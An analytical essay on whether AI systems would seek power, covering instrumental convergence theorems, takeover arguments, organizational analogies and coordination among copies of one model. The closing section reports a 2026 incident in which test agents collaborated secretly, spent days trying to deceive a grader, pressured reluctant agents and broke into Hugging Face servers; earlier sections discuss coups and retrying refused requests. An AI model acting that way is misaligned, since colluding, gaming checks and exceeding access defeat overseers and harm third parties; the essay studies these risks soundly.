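A lasting aim could lead an AI system to seek power even if the aim has nothing to do with ruling anyone. A woman who wants to build a hospital needs money, permits and enough years of life to finish it, whether or not she enjoys being in charge. Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that, similarly, an AI agent will usually get more of what it ultimately wants, whatever that is, if it keeps running, stops others from changing its goals, learns more and gathers resources. Bostrom inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue these things, which is the core of instrumental convergence.

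The computer scientist Stuart Russell points out in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. This answers the argument by LeCun and Zador that intelligence doesn't produce a drive to dominate. A robot sent for coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if it has no such drive and no fear of death. That reason may be weak, though. If the robot also gives weight to obeying its owner, it may let her switch it off before it gets the coffee.

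### What the theorems prove

Alex Turner and colleagues turned this intuition into mathematics in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). A small decision tree shows how their argument works. An agent can let its owner switch it off or it can stay on, and it cares only about where it ends up:

- Switch off: the agent ends up off.
- Stay on: the agent chooses between making coffee, sorting the post and sweeping the floor.

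Suppose the rewards for the four end states are 4, 3, 2 and 1 in some order. Of the 24 possible orders, 6 give "off" the top reward and 18 give it to one of the three jobs, so staying on is the best choice for three quarters of the reward functions.

Turner and colleagues define "most" by taking a reward function, swapping its rewards among the states in every possible way, and counting how many of the resulting versions favour each branch. Their theorem concerns two separate branches where one contains a copy of the other, meaning that after some relabelling of states it offers everything the other does and perhaps more. In that case, at least as many versions favour the larger branch as the smaller one. The theorem assumes a finite number of states, rewards attached to those states, and an agent that always chooses optimally, but nothing about which reward functions developers are likely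 to use.

They define the power of a position s as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)].

V*(s) is the highest total reward the agent can get starting from s, with rewards discounted by a factor of γ per step. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for already being in s, and E averages over the possible reward functions. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each reward in the tree is independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the agent stays forever in the end state it reaches, then being off has a power of 1/2 and being on has a power of 3/4.

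The agent doesn't even have to be good at getting what it wants. One that always chose the end state with the lowest reward would also stay on in 18 of the 24 cases, because the worst outcome is as likely as the best to be one of the three jobs. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended the result to retargetable decision-makers, which a change of settings, such as a different reward function, can redirect towards other outcomes. These include any decision rule that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes (their value to the agent, weighted by probability).

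Applying this to trained systems requires another assumption. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) predicts that trained agents will tend to seek power for most reward functions, but only insofar as they optimize the reward function they were trained on. Turner's own argument that reward need not become a model's goal gives reason to doubt that they do.

### What the theorems leave out

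In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues that such theorems fall well short of what the argument for an AI catastrophe needs. He says the argument must show not only that power would help with many goals, but also that agents are likely to pursue it, and to pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

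Turner and colleagues proved theorems about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, but only conjectured that optimal agents would also gather resources at the expense of others. Power in their sense means being well placed to achieve one's goals, and an agent might want it for a goal such as saving the whales. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who points out that disempowering people could reduce an agent's options, since it might leave fewer agents to interact with.

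Thorstad then imagines replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. In the small tree above, Dreamland could be ten ways of counting sheep. There would be 13 end states, and entering Dreamland would be best for 10/13, or about 77%, of the reward functions. If agents behaved like this, developers could make them harmless by adding pointless options to the off switch. If a sophisticated agent would instead see that all ten ways of counting sheep are much the same, then counting states is a poor guide to its behaviour, including in the original tree.

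His most important objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Most rearrangements of these numbers would give a crime the highest value, but this doesn't make him likely to commit one. The number of such rearrangements would matter only if his upbringing could easily have given him the rearranged values. Whether an AI system is likely to seek power therefore depends on which values training tends to produce, and the theorems don't address that.

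Thorstad is right about the theorems, but his reasons for expecting training to go well are weaker. Russell imagined a superintelligent system that gives everyone tumours because this is the fastest way to test cures for cancer. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would do this, and it refused and gave the right moral reasons. This shows only that the model knows what it should say. Some of the models in Borah's games preferred the sustainable plan when asked about it, yet emptied the pool when they played as kings.

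Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, makes a similar objection to an older model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares. In their model, an agent gives a weight to each region of the universe and moves resources to wherever they add the most value by its own standards. It strips resources from a region it cares nothing about whenever that yields a net gain, and even from one it cares about when the gain elsewhere is greater than the most it could lose there. Thorstad replies that if designers gave a large weight to the region where people live, the agent would move resources towards people. The outcome depends on the weights, and the model doesn't show whether developers would manage to set them as they intended.

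### When convergence predicts behaviour

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) partly answers the sceptics. The philosopher Christian Tarsney models agents that maximize expected utility in decision trees with uncertain results. They may rank the final outcomes in any way, and he doesn't assume that they collect rewards as they move from state to state. To represent ignorance about an agent's goals, he draws its utilities at random. The random process must treat all outcomes alike, rule out no region of possible utilities, and give complete indifference a probability of zero.

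In Tarsney's simplest definition, one position gives an agent more power than another if the agent can bring about every probability distribution over outcomes that the other allows, plus more. He proves that a random agent is more likely to choose the more powerful position. If the extra possibilities extend the old ones in every direction, so that the agent can do at least slightly better whatever it wants, it chooses that position with probability 1. It would also accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get there.

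These results support several of the goals that Omohundro and Bostrom listed. An agent that stays on can usually get the same result as being off if it does nothing, so survival doesn't reduce its choices. Free information doesn't reduce them either, because the agent can ignore it. Money fits less well, because it rarely helps with every conceivable goal.

Most real choices open up some possibilities and close off others, however. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one a random agent would prefer. For example, suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the other, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 3/12, leaving 1/12 for each of the rest. The expected utilities for two kinds of agent are:

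| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Values nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0 | 1 | 11/12 |
| Values one outcome at 1 and nine at 0 | 1/9 | 1/4 |

Nobody can say which position an agent would find more useful without knowing whether it is easy or hard to please. An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the one bad result, while one that is hard to please wants help reaching the one good result.

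The uncertainty shrinks as an agent approaches absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position can be better for an agent that cares only about outcomes, since it could use absolute power to produce whatever any other position offered. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive, but Tarsney adds that an agent might still decline it if its other prospects were already very good or if the downsides of seeking power were too great, as the seizure condition also implies.

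Instrumental convergence is therefore most informative about a single system that could overpower everyone else. Tarsney thinks we may learn little from it about agents in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people can't hope for absolute power and must give up other things to seek more. He also notes that one agent's power doesn't always reduce another's. If several friends order a pizza and each would accept anyone's choice of toppings, each has absolute power over the order. Power becomes at least partly competitive when they want different toppings and won't give way.

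Tarsney's results describe what to expect from an AI system if training leaves its goals unknown. He doesn't claim that real systems will have random goals. He considers agents that dislike seeking power for its own sake, and suggests that if we know nothing about an agent, it is no more likely to dislike this than to like it. But developers can try to train the dislike into a system, so how much his results matter depends on how well that training works.

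### Strange motives and rogue actions

In 2008 Yudkowsky denied that a well-designed AI would share the human tendency to be corrupted by power, and his later argument for an AI takeover doesn't depend on corruption. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares argue that current methods will produce AI systems with a complicated mix of strange drives that happened to lead to high scores in training. In their view, the world such a system would most want would be almost worthless to people, and a superintelligent system could take over and create it. They expect at least one of its many desires to be open-ended, so that a little more matter and energy would always help satisfy it.

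In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Carlsmith grants that AI systems may have strange motives, but objects that one open-ended desire is not enough to make a system attempt a takeover. The system's dislike of the necessary actions or of failure could outweigh that desire. He argues that Yudkowsky and Soares can ignore these dislikes only by assuming that takeover would have practically no downside for the system.

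Carlsmith adds that their reasoning would apply even to an AI with perfect long-term values, because it too could do more good by its own standards if it ruled the world. Strange goals would make the result worse, but the incentive to take over comes from trying to shape the long-term future, whatever the goals are.

He therefore wants AI systems that follow instructions and reject rogue actions because of the kind of actions they are, much as an officer may obey the constitution without asking what a coup would bring him. An agent that refuses to lie in this way won't tell a lie now, even if telling the truth will predictably lead it to tell five lies later. It isn't trying to minimize the total number of lies, so it gains nothing from controlling the world.

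This kind of safety may not require human-like concepts. Image classifiers make mistakes on specially altered pictures that would fool no human, but they still recognize ordinary cats they have never seen. Carlsmith imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that differs from honesty in some odd cases. The AI would still be safe if the two concepts agreed wherever a lie could help it gain power. He thinks small flaws in a concept matter more when a system searches for the best possible world than when it only sorts its available actions into acceptable and unacceptable ones. The search may find a world that scores highly only because of the flaw.

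Yet the idea of relying on this still alarms Carlsmith. Nobody knows whether an AI that rejected rogue actions when they had no real chance of success would also reject them when they could succeed. He hopes that systems of intermediate ability, whose opportunities developers can still restrict, will help find a safer method before anyone builds a superintelligence.

### The pressure from long tasks

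Developers may create long-term optimizers deliberately, because customers want AI systems to achieve results that take years. Of the reasons to expect such optimizers, Carlsmith takes this one most seriously. An AI told to make as much money as possible over ten years has a reason to avoid being off in year three. If it also has rules against lying or resisting shutdown, the profit goal will give it a reason to get around them. It might find a harmful plan that technically breaks none of them, a problem known as the "nearest unblocked neighbor". Making every rule absolute could make the AI useless, because it would avoid even small risks of breaking one.

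A reader of Carlsmith's essay expects ordinary training to produce this conflict. The reader thinks training will direct most of a system's intelligence towards results and add rules only as an outer layer, so the system would treat an order to stop as an obstacle to finishing its task.

Carlsmith answers that companies may want results over several years but have little reason to want a system that optimizes the entire future. The system could also pursue a result only because someone told it to, in which case telling it to stop would remove its reason to continue. Many useful jobs, such as watching other AI systems for suspicious behaviour, need only short-term goals.

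Whether training produces obedience of this kind depends partly on how developers score interruptions. If they count every interrupted task as a failure, avoiding interruption raises the score, so under the replicator equation that behavior should spread. If they give full marks for stopping when told, avoiding interruption no longer raises the score on those tasks. The system could still learn to avoid situations where anyone would tell it to stop, unless the scoring covered that too.

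### Which goals make power useful

Instrumental convergence doesn't depend on human psychology, but it does depend on what an agent's goal is like. Four invented agents show the difference.

| Goal | What power would add |
|---|---|
| Finish a coding task within ten minutes | Almost nothing, because there is no time to use it |
| Keep one laboratory freezer cold for ten years | Some protection against power cuts and interference |
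| Earn as much money as possible in ten years | A great deal, because the agent never has enough |
| Earn as much as possible, using only plans the owner would approve | Just as much, but the agent rejects any plan to seize it |

None of these agents enjoys power. The third would still have a reason to seize it, without the motives that evolution gave kings, and the fourth would be safe only as long as it judged its owner's wishes correctly. The freezer's guardian is harder to predict. Its owner already gives it most of what it wants, so it would gain little from rebelling, but if rebellion had no downside and were certain to succeed, even a slightly colder freezer would be reason enough. Companies and government agencies also pursue goals for decades without emotions of their own, so they are the closest human test of this argument.

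## Organizations that pursue power

An organization has no genes, so it can't have inherited a desire for status. Companies, government agencies and states still often expand when they get the chance. This supports a structural analogy with AI if their situation pushes them to expand, but it is only more evidence about humans if they expand because their leaders desire status.

### When a group is an agent

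*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) argues that statements like "Microsoft wants higher profits" can be literally true, and not just shorthand for what managers want. List defines an agent as something that represents how things are, represents how it would like them to be, and can use the first representation to act on the second. Economists explain firms as agents, and many scholars of international relations explain states the same way. If we can't explain an organization's behaviour without treating it as an agent, List thinks we have a provisional reason to believe that it is one. Workers on strike don't pass this test, because their individual aims are enough to explain what they do.

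List and the philosopher Philip Pettit had earlier shown that a group can reach a conclusion that most of its members reject. Suppose a company's three directors agree to buy a rival only if the purchase is both legal and profitable. Anna thinks it is both. Ben thinks it is legal but unprofitable, and Carla thinks it is profitable but illegal. If they vote on each question separately, they decide by two to one that the purchase is legal and by two to one that it is profitable. The company therefore buys its rival, although Ben and Carla both oppose the purchase.

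But Ben may foresee this and vote that the purchase is illegal just to stop it. An observer who studied only the board as a whole would then miss the reason for the decision. *Accounting for groups* makes a similar point with records from a powerful international regulatory board. The board's departures from List and Pettit's rules were straightforward to explain by looking at individual members. A company can therefore be an agent in List's sense and still expand because its directors enjoy running something big.

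### Officials and their budgets

Niskanen (1968), in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*, gave a reason for agencies to expand that doesn't depend on officials being vain. He listed what the head of an agency might want: salary, perks, reputation, power, patronage, ease of managing the agency and ease of making changes. He argued that a bigger budget helps with all of them. Even an official who cared little about money and wanted to serve the public would then try to increase the budget. This is an example of instrumental convergence, although the list also includes power as something officials may want for itself.

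Niskanen's other assumption is that an agency offers the legislature its whole output for its whole budget, and the legislature can only accept or reject the offer. Customers in a shop can stop buying when one more unit isn't worth its price, but the legislature can't, so the agency can keep expanding until the service as a whole is worth no more than it costs.

In his numerical example, the public values the Qth unit of a service at 200 − Q, and producing Q units costs 75 + Q/4 per unit. A competitive industry would produce 100 units and sell them for 100 each. The public would pay 10,000 for something it valued at 15,000, and so gain 5,000. An agency can expand until

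200Q − Q²/2 = 75Q + Q²/4,

where the left side is the total value to the public and the right side is the total cost. It then produces about 167 units on a budget of 19,444, and the public gains nothing. The last unit is worth 33 and adds 158 to the agency's costs. An auditor would find no waste, because the agency produces its excessive output as cheaply as possible. Its suppliers earn more than they would from a competitive industry, so Niskanen expected them to help officials campaign for larger budgets.

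Dunleavy (1985), in *Bureaucrats, Budgets and the Growth of the State*, criticized economic models of this kind and developed a rival one. Dollery and Hamburger (1995), in *The Dunleavy and Niskanen Models of Bureaucracy*, explain his point that an agency's officials have different interests. Senior officials do most of the work of winning a budget increase, while their juniors get most of the benefit. Much of the money may also go to people outside the agency. If an agency spends $10 million on its own staff and offices and pays out $990 million in pensions, another $100 million for pensions does little for the staff, but its leaders have to defend the increase in public.

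Dunleavy therefore expected senior officials to care more about interesting work. They would try to stay close to ministers, keep their discretion and hand routine services to other bodies. He called this "bureau-shaping". Such officials are still pursuing their own interests, including influence, but they can do it by making their agency smaller.

Dollery and Hamburger tested both models on the Australian federal government. Niskanen's model predicted that agencies would grow steadily, and Dunleavy's predicted that small policy units would split off from large service providers. Of the 142 agencies that existed in 1982–83, 46 had closed by 1991–92, and the government had created 67 new ones. Total staff fell from about 248,000 to 230,000, mostly because staff moved to government corporations outside the budget. Only 15 of the new agencies clearly fitted Dunleavy's pattern.

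The agencies that survived give Niskanen some support, since their average staff rose by 17%, from 317 to 371, when the ten largest and ten smallest are excluded. But this figure also leaves out the 46 agencies that closed, so it exaggerates how well a typical agency did. Regulators, tax collectors and benefit offices grew, while defence and internal services shrank, as one might expect under a centre-left government short of money. Dollery and Hamburger suspect that the government had more control over its officials than either model allows.

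Other evidence also gives Niskanen's theory little support. *The Budget-maximizing bureaucrat* (Blais and Dion, 1991) collects appraisals of the theory. One chapter, *Bureaucrats and Budgetary Outcomes* (Kiewiet, 1991), cites a 1977 estimate that rising public demand explained only about half of the growth of the public sector. Ambitious officials might explain some of the other half, but so might many other things.

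In a survey reported by Government Executive (2002), the political scientist Julie Dolan compared the views of senior US officials and the public on 15 federal programmes. The officials wanted more spending than the public did on only two of them, the environment and foreign aid. On Social Security, 47% of the public but fewer than 10% of the officials wanted to spend more. Officials may request more money at work than they favour in a survey. Still, Burke (2006), in *Altruism, accountability, and transparency*, concludes that most later tests of Niskanen's model have shown it to have limited validity.

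### Leaders who become hard to replace

In *Political Parties* (1911), the sociologist Robert Michels asked why socialist parties that campaigned for democracy were so undemocratic themselves. His main example was the German Social Democratic Party. A party with hundreds of thousands of members can't decide everything in a meeting, so it hires full-time officials. They learn law, finance and public speaking, and they control the party's newspapers and funds. Ordinary members have neither the time nor the knowledge to challenge them. The officials also come to depend on the party for their living, so they avoid confrontations that might destroy it, even those its original aims require.

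Michels thought this would happen in any large organization and called it the iron law of oligarchy. Much of his argument depends only on expertise and control of information. But he also appealed to the members' gratitude and the leaders' growing love of power, so an analogy from his law to AI is partly structural and partly psychological.

It also has exceptions. In *Union Democracy* (1956), Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman studied the International Typographical Union, an American printers' union in which two parties regularly competed for office and replaced each other. One of their explanations was that printing was well paid and respected, so a defeated union president could go back to it without losing much, whereas a defeated miners' leader would have to go back down the mine. In the seizure condition, a comfortable life after office raises C, the value of playing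 by the rules.

### Competition for survival

Organizations could become more expansionist even if nobody in them wanted to expand. In 1977 the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued that organizations are hard to change, so a population of them changes mostly as some fail and new ones replace them. Their approach became known as organizational ecology.

Suppose an industry has equal numbers of small and large firms, and that 10% of the small ones and 5% of the large ones fail each year. After 20 years, 12% of the small firms and 36% of the large ones are left, so large firms make up three quarters of the survivors. They became the majority only because small firms failed more often, but an observer might conclude that firms have a drive to be large.

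But competition doesn't always favour larger organizations. The sociologist Glenn Carroll found in the 1980s that when a few big newspapers dominate a city, they compete for the average reader and leave room for small papers with specialized audiences. Competition then removes medium-sized general-interest papers, while a neighbourhood weekly can stay small for decades. Even Niskanen thought that agencies would waste less if they had to compete, because a legislature with alternatives can turn down a bad offer.

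States face harsher competition because no higher authority will reliably rescue them. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Kenneth Waltz argued that each state must therefore look after itself, whatever its leaders are like. A state that neglects its defences may suffer for it, and others learn from its example. One state's weapons also frighten its neighbours, who arm in turn, even if none of them wants a war.

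Waltz and John Mearsheimer agreed that no one protects states, but they disagreed about how much power states would want. Waltz thought that states normally seek enough power to be safe, because a state that grows too strong drives the others into an alliance against it. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), Mearsheimer argued that a great power is safest if it dominates its own region, because it can't be sure what its rivals intend or how much strength it will need in twenty years. How much power states want depends on details such as how easily others can join forces and whether attack is easier than defence.

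### Organizations that stay small or close

Many organizations don't fit these theories of expansion. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948, and Iceland has no standing army. Both have had treaties with stronger countries that made going without one much less risky. London's organizing committee for the 2012 Olympics dissolved after the Games, as such committees normally do. The Atlantic Philanthropies, a foundation that gave away about $8 billion, closed in 2020 because its founder, Chuck Feeney, wanted to spend the money in his lifetime.

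The US Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline fares and routes, is a more surprising case. Its chairman in 1977–78, the economist Alfred Kahn, campaigned for deregulation, and the board closed at the end of 1984. Kahn could return to a professorship, and a larger board would not have furthered his goals.

These organizations had a protector, a task with an end, or someone outside who could close them. None of them had a rival that would destroy it if it stopped growing. Their leaders also had somewhere else to go. But most of the organizations were staffed by people who presumably liked status as much as anyone else, which suggests that a drive for status isn't enough to make an organization expand.

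### The people inside

One objection is that every organization in this history had a human staff. Niskanen's officials want reputation, Michels's leaders come to love power, and states arm themselves because particular people feel afraid or proud. What looks like institutional behaviour may be human ambition backed by an organization's resources.

One way to separate a leader's influence from the organization's is to see what happens when the leader changes. In 2003 the economists Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar followed top managers who moved between large American firms and found that some took their habits with them, including a tendency to buy other companies. But in 2013 Edward Fee, Charles Hadlock and Joshua Pierce looked at firms that lost a chief executive for reasons such as death or illness, and found no unusually large policy changes afterwards. Boards may therefore have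 been hiring managers who tended to buy companies because they had already decided to do so. Personality seems to matter less than it first appeared, at least in large firms.

Even if expansion continues under a new leader, that leader is also human. Replacing one general with another shows whether the first general's character mattered, but not whether an army would expand without anyone who enjoyed commanding it. Researchers learn more by comparing similar leaders in different situations. If managers with similar backgrounds expand where rivals threaten them but don't expand where a regulator protects their market, competition explains the difference, though it may still act through human fear and pride.

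Experiments with AI agents could remove the remaining doubt. Researchers could have language models run simulated agencies, varying only whether a larger budget improves the models' score. If the models asked for more money even when it didn't improve their score, imitation of human officials would be a likely cause. If they asked only when it did, and this held under many different roles, Niskanen's incentives would be enough to produce budget-seeking without a status drive. The elections run by Seyedin and colleagues came close to this experiment, and the models made fewer deals when office cost them money.

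### When institutions no longer need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) use the history of institutions to argue that AI could be dangerous without being ambitious. They think economies and governments have served people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions couldn't work without people. Wages have made up about 60% of US national income for more than a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Governments have needed people to pay taxes and serve as soldiers. The paper cites research that links this dependence to public schools and wider political rights.

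A selfish ruler who takes 40% of whatever his subjects produce would still build schools if they cost him 10 and raised his subjects' output by 50, because he would collect another 20 and come out 10 ahead. If machines did most of the work and the schools raised human output by only 10, he would collect another 4 and lose 6 overall, so he would stop building them even though he was no more selfish than before.

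The rentier state, which relies on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes, is the closest thing to a historical test. Kulveit and colleagues point out that such governments can act more independently of their citizens and buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's coauthors, summed up the argument as "Life can only get so bad when you're needed" in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast.

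Competition makes the process hard to stop. A company that insists on human oversight may lose business to one that lets AI systems decide faster, and a government may likewise fear falling behind other countries. Taxing AI profits and sharing out the money would help support people, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that it would also make them dependent on the state when the state no longer depended on them.

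Norway gives some reason for doubt. It has been rich in oil since the 1970s and is still among the most democratic countries, probably because it had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil. Pensioners also do well in many democracies, even though they no longer work, because they vote in large numbers. Institutions can evidently keep serving people they don't need economically. But Norway still taxes its citizens and needs them to staff its hospitals and ministries, so it hasn't lost its dependence on them in the way Kulveit and colleagues imagine.

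Duvenaud's best reason for hope is that AI systems that really serve their users could warn people about the danger and help them act together. He doubts this will be enough, because people foresaw the danger of world wars and still failed to prevent them, and governments might not let citizens use an AI that was good at organizing opposition. His argument is persuasive about which way institutions would be pushed, but much weaker on how fast and how far they would move, because no country has ever run without human labour.

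### What carries over to AI

Niskanen's reasoning applies to an AI agent if more resources improve its score and its owner can't tell how much it needs. Suppose an agent can ask for another hour of computing that costs $100 and adds $40 to the result's value. If the scoring rule counts the result and ignores the cost, training will favour asking. But the owner, unlike a legislature, can run copies of the agent on the same task with different budgets and compare the results. She can also subtract the cost from the score. Since the theory predicts the behaviour of human agencies poorly even without these remedies, it is little more than a reason to check an AI agent's requests.

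Dunleavy argues that officials prefer interesting work to routine work such as paying pensions. That preference is human, and nothing suggests that language models share it. His point that members of a group won't necessarily try to increase the group's budget transfers better to AI. Ten AI agents in one department have little reason to enlarge it if each is scored separately, but they do have a reason if they all receive the department's score.

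An AI system could also become as hard to replace as one of Michels's party officials, without loving power or intending to entrench itself. If a company lets one system run its accounts for five years, there may be no employee left who understands them. The company can reduce this risk by keeping readable records and regularly having a different system do the job.

Competition for survival is the most worrying of these mechanisms, because it doesn't depend on what any agent wants. It applies first to the companies that use AI. Firms that give AI systems more authority will become the norm if they outlast those that don't, much as the large firms did in the example above. This is most likely where speed decides who wins and the damage falls on outsiders, as it might in financial trading or cyber conflict. It is less likely in industries like aviation, where customers notice failures and regulators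 hold every firm to the same rules.

Waltz's argument would apply to AI systems themselves only if they could destroy one another, had aims that required them to survive, and couldn't count on anyone to protect them. Two AI agents in the same company don't meet all three conditions, because their owner can stop either of them. Governments in an arms race are already close to meeting them, and each may give its AI systems weapons and authority because it fears that the other will.

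## The need for many helpers, and copies of one model

A government that gives weapons and authority to AI systems needs fewer soldiers and officials. Until now every ruler has depended on large numbers of them, and any of them could refuse an order, carry it out badly or warn somebody. This dependence limits rulers whatever their motives, so an argument based on it is a structural analogy. Whether the limit would remain depends on what AI systems in those jobs would do if one person asked all of them for the same thing.

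### Why nobody seizes a state alone

In *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741), the philosopher David Hume found it surprising that a few people so easily govern many, because the governed are always stronger. He concluded that rulers are supported only by opinion, by which he meant mainly people's beliefs that the government benefits them and has a right to rule. Hume wrote that even a tyrant such as a sultan of Egypt, who might drive his harmless subjects like animals, had to lead his own soldiers by their opinions.

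A dictator can't rule without allies, and those allies are the people best placed to remove him. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders such as ministers or officers removed 205 of them, and popular uprisings removed only 32.

But the allies have to act together. In *Seizing Power* (2014), Naunihal Singh argued that a military coup is a coordination game, in which each soldier mainly wants to be on the same side as the others. A soldier on the losing side may go to prison, and an army that splits may start a civil war. Soldiers therefore join the side they expect to win, even if they prefer the other. This is why plotters hurry to seize the broadcasting station, where they can announce that they have already won. In Spain in February 1981, armed Civil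 Guards held the parliament hostage, but King Juan Carlos went on television in uniform to tell the army to defend the constitution, and the coup collapsed.

If Singh is right, needing many helpers restrains a usurper less than their number suggests, because they watch one another and can all change sides at once. But he still has to recruit some of them beforehand, and any recruit may inform on him. In 1605 an anonymous letter warned Lord Monteagle to stay away from Parliament, and the search that followed found Guy Fawkes with the gunpowder. If each of 20 recruits has an independent 5% chance of informing, there is a 64% chance that at least one will.

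### Twenty helpers and twenty copies

Suppose a plot needs 20 helpers, a single refusal would stop it, and each helper complies with probability 0.9. If they decide independently, the probability that all of them comply is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If they are identical copies of one model in identical situations, and all do the same thing, the probability is 90%, because the other 19 copies add no further chance of a refusal.

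Most real groups fall somewhere between these cases. To represent one, draw a compliance rate q for the whole group at random, then let each helper comply independently with probability q. If q follows a Beta(0.9, 0.1) distribution, which puts most of its weight near 0 and 1, each helper still complies 90% of the time on average, and the correlation between any two helpers is 0.5. The probability that all 20 comply is the average of q²⁰, which works out as

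(0.9/1) × (1.9/2) × … × (19.9/20) ≈ 0.69.

The table also shows what happens if the plot can succeed with only 15 of the 20, and how often everyone refuses.

| Helpers | All 20 comply | At least 15 comply | All 20 refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 12% | 99% | Practically never |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 69% | 87% | 0.7% |
| Identical | 90% | 90% | 10% |

Identical copies all comply or all refuse, so a usurper who relies on them may end up with no helpers. If he needs only 15 of 20 helpers and each is very likely to comply, independent ones serve him slightly better, because he is almost certain to find enough. Identical copies help him most when the typical helper is reluctant. If each helper is as likely to refuse as to comply, at least 15 of 20 independent ones comply only 2% of the time, while identical copies all comply half the time.

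For copies, the 90% describes our uncertainty about what the one model would do, and a usurper can reduce that uncertainty by asking a single copy in private. If the copy refuses, he can delete the conversation and try another wording, whereas sounding out a colonel could get him arrested. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, 20 attempts would give him an 88% chance of finding a wording that works. The real chance could be much lower, since a model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse similar ones. The developer can also run these tests first and train the model to refuse any wordings that succeed.

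### Sharing weights, predicting and communicating

Agents have correlated dispositions when they tend to make the same choice because of a shared cause, such as having the same weights. They don't have to know about one another. Two copies of a model that check invoices for different banks may both accept the same forgery. Different contexts weaken the correlation, because a copy told to look for fraud may catch a forgery that a copy told to keep customers happy would accept.

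A copy that knows about the others might also predict them. Singh's soldiers have to guess what their comrades will do, but a copy can ask what it would do in their place. This could change the decision of the ambitious AI with the threshold of 0.27 if the attempt works only when all 20 agents join. If it expects each of the other 19 to join independently with probability 0.9, it puts the chance of success at 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.14, which is below its threshold, so it stays loyal. If it is sure that the others will choose whatever it chooses, it puts the chance close to 1 and joins without exchanging any messages.

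Decision theorists disagree about whether an agent should base its choice on what that choice suggests its copies will do, since it doesn't cause them to do it. A copy could also predict the others wrongly if their contexts differ from its own. The same reasoning can favour loyalty, since a copy that expects the others not to rebel has no reason to rebel alone.

Communication lets agents coordinate even when they have different tasks or weights. It also leaves messages that an overseer can read, whereas agents that coordinate only by predicting each other's actions leave none. Sharing weights doesn't guarantee agreement. In the elections that Seyedin and colleagues ran, challengers from the same model split the vote.

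### The Hugging Face incident

The best evidence so far about copies acting together comes from an accident in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined what the agents did and why. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations.

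OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use a particular flaw to break into a program and bring back a secret code. Each agent was supposed to work alone. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and OpenAI later reported that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. On the evening of July 8, an agent with an impossible task found that it could leave notes in a store of software packages that the other agents also used, and asked them for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted more than 1,000 messages. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

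About 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and about 5% were GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents quickly understood one another's extremely terse messages. Wijk and colleagues think this may be because the agents were the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

But sharing weights did not make all the instances behave alike. Most of the agents OpenAI started never used the message board. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents were also more likely to use the board if OpenAI let them reason for longer.

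The agents were trying to get a passing score. They soon worked out how to produce the secret codes without breaking into the programs, but they believed that a grader would read the records of their work and fail any agent that had cheated. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI used no such grader, so the agents could have submitted the codes. Instead, hundreds of them spent days looking for ways to deceive the grader, and adding more copies to the project did not correct the mistaken belief.

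The agents' cooperation looked like that of a hastily assembled organization. One agent inherited notes from another with the same task and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all assignments. Agents divided up the work, claimed ownership of shared files and adopted commands for pausing or vetoing a plan. These arrangements sometimes failed. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky proposal, then went ahead because nobody had answered.

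Some agents gave up their own chances to help the rest. Recruiters looked for agents that had nearly used up their computing budgets and persuaded them to run experiments that could ruin their own tasks. One agent agreed, then tried to delay its experiment by two hours. Another agent told it that it had no score left to lose and that the information would save hundreds of others, and the reluctant agent apparently went ahead.

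The same search led agents to attack Hugging Face, where they hoped to find data showing how the grader worked. Early on July 11, one of them showed that it could extract data from the company's servers. Participation among agents on the board then rose quickly from about 20% to over 90%, and about 700 joined in all. As in the coups Singh studied, most joined once the attempt seemed to be working, but unlike the soldiers in those coups, the agents had little reason to fear being on the losing side.

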